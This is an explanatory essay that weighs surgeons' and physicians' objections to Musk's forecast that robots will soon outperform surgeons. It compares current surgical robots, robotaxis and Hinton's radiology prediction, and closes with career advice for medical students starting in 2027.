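Most of the surgeons and physicians who answered Musk accepted that machines will take over some surgery but disputed his date, and a few argued that a robot could never do the whole job. Caplan, the New York University bioethicist, told The Independent that the three-year claim was "not credible", but said robot doctors were coming. Hostility to AI does not seem to explain the scepticism. Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026), an article by a trainee surgeon in Britain, cites an international survey in which 80% of surgeons expected AI to benefit surgery and 97% were willing to use it in their practice.

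### A tool in the surgeon's hand

Bharat Mody, an Indian orthopaedic surgeon, told the broadcaster NDTV that what companies market as surgical robotics is still "a tool in the surgeon's hand". The trainee in Future Medicine wrote that trained surgeons fully operate all the robots now used in surgery. Surgeons also controlled the humanoids in San Diego remotely. Phelan (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Just Performed Surgery Using Standard Medical Tools*, wrote that these robots used "their bare android hands", but mounts held their instruments.

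Both descriptions are nearly right. The main exceptions are machines such as bone-milling robots. Dupont, the Boston engineer, called these "a dumb form of automation" in his Harvard Gazette interview because they only follow a plan.

Mody added, without giving a source, that truly autonomous surgery accounts for less than 0.0001% of surgical work worldwide. That would be fewer than about 313 of the Lancet Commission's 313 million operations a year. The true number is probably zero if "truly autonomous" means that no human takes part, and far higher than 313 if it includes LASIK, which hundreds of thousands of people have every year.

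Lenworth Jacobs, a trauma surgeon in Connecticut, instead overstated what robots had done. He wrote in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026) that robots had removed gallbladders autonomously and that robot-assisted surgery had reached Level 4. But SRT-H completed only one phase of gallbladder removal, on organs from dead pigs.

What robots can do in 2026 does not settle what they will do in 2029, so the objection also depends on a reason to expect slow change. The trainee argues that Musk confuses the rapid progress of robots in controlled industrial settings with their much slower progress in hospitals. Most companies also prefer to build machines that assist surgeons, because these fit existing rules and reach the market sooner. Tesla has enough money to take the slower route, so other companies' caution is weak evidence against Musk's claim. In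 the ten years since STAR first stitched the bowels of live pigs, no similar robot has moved on to patients, which is stronger evidence.

### Varied anatomy and "programming"

Caplan said there is "too much human variability to permit accurate programming". Mohan Keshavamurthy, who directs kidney care at Fortis Hospitals in Bengaluru, told NDTV that every patient is unique and that surgeons have to assess billions of possibilities in a split second. Mody doubted that even the most advanced robots could reliably understand an individual patient's anatomy.

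"Programming" describes STAR but not SRT-H, which learned from demonstrations. Learning systems can also succeed despite a huge number of possibilities. The board game Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. However, AlphaGo could play millions of practice games against itself and could always see the whole board, and a surgical robot has neither advantage.

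The objection is more convincing when it concerns experience. Hürriyet Daily News' *Doctors reject Elon Musk's claims robots will replace surgeons* quotes the Turkish doctor Deniz Demiryürek as saying that a machine loaded with every known scenario would still struggle with unexpected combinations. The SRT-H experiment could not test his claim, because the researchers had discarded the gallbladders with abnormal anatomy.

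In November 2026 Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, showed how digital replicas can be used to test a robot's response to unfamiliar situations, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). A simulation can present a rare anatomy a thousand times in a day, which no hospital could do. But it can only include variations that its designers thought of or found in their data, and the simulated tissue has to behave like real tissue.

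Caplan also said that some surgery "borders on art", giving plastic surgery and the repair of burns and injuries as examples. Such surgery is likely to be hard to automate because no two burns are alike and surgeons may disagree about which result is best, so engineers would have no clear score to train a robot on. Artistry alone is a weak barrier, since AI now produces competent pictures and music.

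### The comparison with robot taxis

Caplan said robot surgeons were far off because robots still could not safely drive taxis or delivery trucks through city streets, and surgery was "just as hard". His claim about taxis was already out of date when he spoke in January 2026. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has carried members of the public in Phoenix without a driver since 2020 and now also operates in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers. The researchers include Waymo employees, but the difference is large. Tesla's robotaxis also drive without supervision now.

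If surgery is only as hard as driving, Caplan's comparison now supports Musk on whether a robot could do it, but still favours Caplan on timing. In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla did not begin its robotaxi service until June 2025, and it started with an employee in each car.

Robert Pearl, the former Permanente chief executive, argues in The Fulcrum that surgery should be easier to automate than driving. He writes that an operating room is a controlled space and that anatomy is more predictable than a street, where a car has to distinguish a scrap of paper from a child. He is right that the room is controlled, but a driverless car that cannot interpret a scene can usually brake and wait for help, whereas a robot that stops halfway through cutting an artery leaves the patient bleeding.

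### Judgement when something goes wrong

*‘The Surgeon’s Machine’ authors envision AI-powered future with doctors in control* (Mullick, 2026) quotes Mahendra Bhandari, a urologist who witnessed the development of robotic surgery in Detroit. He said that if an AI model operates on a patient, "the harm may be irreversible in the next second". Ali Yılmaz, one of the Turkish doctors, said that machines cannot manage complications by themselves. Martin Pham, a neurosurgeon at the University of California San Diego, went further, saying that robotics "can never replace surgical judgment", according to Moneywise.

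The experiments so far mostly support the doctors. None required STAR, SRT-H or the Seoul robot to control a serious haemorrhage alone. SRT-H's high-level policy checks the images once every three seconds, and blood from a torn artery can cover a camera in less time. But engineers could shorten the interval, and computers can react much faster than people, so the robot may eventually have the advantage in the "split seconds" that Keshavamurthy mentioned.

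Choosing the right response is harder than reacting quickly. MAI-DxO outperformed physicians in simulated diagnosis, which suggests that AI can already judge well when somebody else supplies the findings. That makes Pham's "never" hard to defend. But for Musk's forecast to come true, Optimus would have to handle emergencies by 2029, and nobody has yet shown a robot handling a surgical emergency without a person in control.

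Caplan's point that it "will take years to compare outcomes" has held up best. (NDTV reported his "years" as "decades".) Even a trial of a single operation would probably end after Musk's first deadline, though Optimus could in principle outperform surgeons before a trial proved it.

### Someone to talk to and someone responsible

Jacobs wrote that when he needed major surgery, he chose a surgeon who had done the operation many times. He also valued the explanation beforehand, seeing the surgeon just before and after the operation, and being able to ask questions on the morning rounds. He called such reassurance "irreplaceable". Sanjay Singh, an Indian paediatrician, told NDTV that doctors both treat and heal, and that human touch is essential to healing. Eric Topol, an American cardiologist, hopes AI will do the notes and charts so that doctors have more time to look at their patients.

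These are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but weaker reasons to have the clinician perform the operation. A doctor could explain the operation, visit the patient afterwards and talk to the family even if a robot had operated. Many patients also have less contact with their surgeon than Jacobs did. He acknowledged that shift work and care by several surgeons had already distanced surgeons from patients.

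Patients may insist on a human anyway. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, only 3% of Americans said they would be comfortable having AI alone read their medical scans, while 81% preferred a combination of AI and a person, Moneywise reports. Even fewer would presumably let a robot operate alone. Pearl expects trust to grow with experience, as it did with cash machines, which many people at first feared would lose their deposits. But people had years to get used to cash machines, and Musk's timetable leaves little time for that. Patients would probably also change their minds if published data showed that robots' patients died half as often as surgeons' patients.

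The trainee in Future Medicine and Jacobs both asked who would be accountable for a robot's mistake. This is a substantial obstacle to using the robot, but it doesn't limit the robot's skill, and courts and legislators could resolve it. epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn’t ready* (2026) summarises an analysis by surgeons and researchers at King's College London, who expect surgeons to remain the main decision-makers and say that the necessary rules do not yet exist. Jacobs also warned of cyberattacks, which have already disrupted hospital records and equipment. Running copies of the same software on many robots would increase this danger.

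### Doctors who are closer to Musk

Pearl predicts the earliest date of any doctor who replied. He wrote after Musk's remarks of November 2025, so his "five years or 10" means about 2031 to 2036. He expects an AI model to learn from tens of thousands of recorded operations by matching the camera footage to the surgeon's hand movements at the console. SRT-H learned in much the same way on a small scale. Pearl says the building blocks already exist, which is too optimistic given how little the robots have done in living bodies. But he is right that the timing also depends on cooperation, as Intuitive's refusal to share its data shows.

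Other surgeons agree with Musk that robots will take over more of surgery, but expect it to take longer. In Becker's *How soon until AI physically replaces surgeons?*, Bryce Basques, a spine surgeon at Brown University, predicted that an AI-based robot would one day operate "as well as or better than the average surgeon". That is an easier standard than Musk's, which is the best surgeons. Basques expects robots to take over one step at a time. A robot that Medtronic is bringing out shows the path for a screw, which the surgeon then inserts. A later one might let the surgeon relieve pressure on the nerves, and the one after that might do so by itself. Basques was unsure whether robots would take over the whole procedure during his career.

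In the same discussion, Ashvin Dewan, an orthopaedic surgeon in Houston, was hopeful about world models, AI systems that learn to predict what happens next in a physical scene. He imagined a robot that had assisted at 60,000 knee replacements, 1,000 of them with the same surgeon, and so knew what that surgeon would want next. "Then, one day, it'll come for our hands as well," he said. Having robots assist first fits the evidence on humanoids so far.

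Erkal Ziylan, a general surgeon in Turkey, thought it might take 30 or 40 years for robots to play a much deeper role in surgery. None of these doctors explained how they arrived at a number. Surgeons know what an operation requires, but most are not experts on how fast AI improves. Their jobs are also at stake, while Musk has an interest in selling robots.

Krieger, who led the SRT-H work, told AARP that robots would assist surgeons without replacing their experience, just as cars have gained brake and lane assistance but kept their steering wheels. That analogy is quickly becoming outdated, because Amazon's Zoox has offered rides in Las Vegas in cars without steering wheels since September 2025.

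Mody is sceptical about robots but expects AI to do much of doctors' routine thinking, such as diagnosis. He told NDTV that fewer people may need to go to medical school because one doctor may do the work of ten. He cited no evidence for that number. If it applied to all medical work, the United States could provide today's care with about 100,000 doctors instead of roughly a million. An increase of only about 15% in each doctor's output would cover the shortage of 141,160 doctors that HRSA expects in 2038. The change Mody predicts is therefore a bigger threat to most medical students than a robot that can operate.

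### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, gave career advice similar to Musk's at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years. Like Musk, he allowed that it might take longer, in his case ten years.

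Ten years after the forecast, hospitals still need radiologists. Future Medicine reports that their number in Britain has grown by about 5% a year for five years, or 28% in total. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in the United States had grown by 55% since the forecast. Hinton told Lohr that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A commentary in Fortune in November 2026 contrasted his advice with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists run the scanners and do not interpret the scans, so their shortage is poor evidence about radiologists.

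The growth in staff does not show that AI reads scans worse than people do, because hospitals could have hired more radiologists even if a program outperformed them on many kinds of image. Doctors were ordering more scans, and radiologists also take biopsies, advise colleagues and answer for the diagnosis. Hinton's advice was wrong even if his forecast about skill was partly right. Musk also draws a conclusion about careers from a forecast about skill, and the skill he predicts is harder to automate, since scans are already digital and a program that reads them never has to touch a patient.

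One failed forecast doesn't show that Musk's will fail. AI is far more capable than it was in 2016, and people who doubt a prediction tend to remember famous failures. The radiology case is also less reassuring for students than it seems. Hinton predicted five years, and more than ten have passed without his forecast coming true. If Musk's three years stretch by the same factor, Optimus will outperform the best surgeons some time after the start of 2032, when a surgeon who entered medical school in 2027 would still be in training.

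### A student who starts in 2027

An American student who starts medical school in August 2027 will be in the middle of her second year at Musk's first deadline and in the middle of her third at the later one. She will not have to choose surgery or another field until she applies for a residency in the autumn of 2030, and by then she will know whether Musk was right about surgeons. So even if she believes him, his forecast is a reason to wait before choosing surgery but not to avoid medical school.

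| Career | Training ends | What would make the training a waste |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 2034 | AI diagnoses and treats most patients, and someone with less training does the physical examinations |
| Psychiatrist | 2035 | Patients accept treatment from AI, including in crises, and the law lets it prescribe drugs |
| General surgeon | 2036 | Robots perform most operations, including emergencies, and hospitals do not need surgeons to select patients or take over |
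| Neurosurgeon | 2038 | The same for the brain and spine |

If she does choose surgery, all the conditions in her row would have to hold at once: Optimus would have to be more skilled than she is, hospitals would have to own enough of the robots and have permission to let them operate alone, and her training would have to be useless for any other medical job. If Pearl's later date is right, that might be starting to happen just as she qualifies. The Future Medicine trainee is more confident, and tells students who apply now that there will be a surgical training post for them, though the work will have changed.

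A current medical student's career would last until the 2060s, so Musk's prediction could come true 15 years late and still cut it in half. Medical graduates who borrow typically owe around $200,000, and surgeons then spend at least five years on a resident's salary. A student who only wants to operate is taking a real risk.

Fewer than one in five American doctors work in a surgical speciality, even counting obstetricians and eye surgeons. For the rest, diagnostic software matters more than a robot's surgical skill. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports that the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. That share could be much larger by 2034. But even if it reached half, the country would not need fewer doctors if people responded to cheaper and quicker care by using more of it, as they appear to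 have done with scans.

Whether the advice is sound also depends on what the student would do instead. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Musk thought careers in technology were a more rational choice, but in the interview he called every kind of education pointless. If AI outdoes people at all work with information, a degree in law or software will be no safer than one in medicine. Avoiding medical school would make sense only if machines replaced doctors well before they replaced most other professionals. That seems unlikely, since doctors need a licence, examine people in person and are legally responsible for the result.
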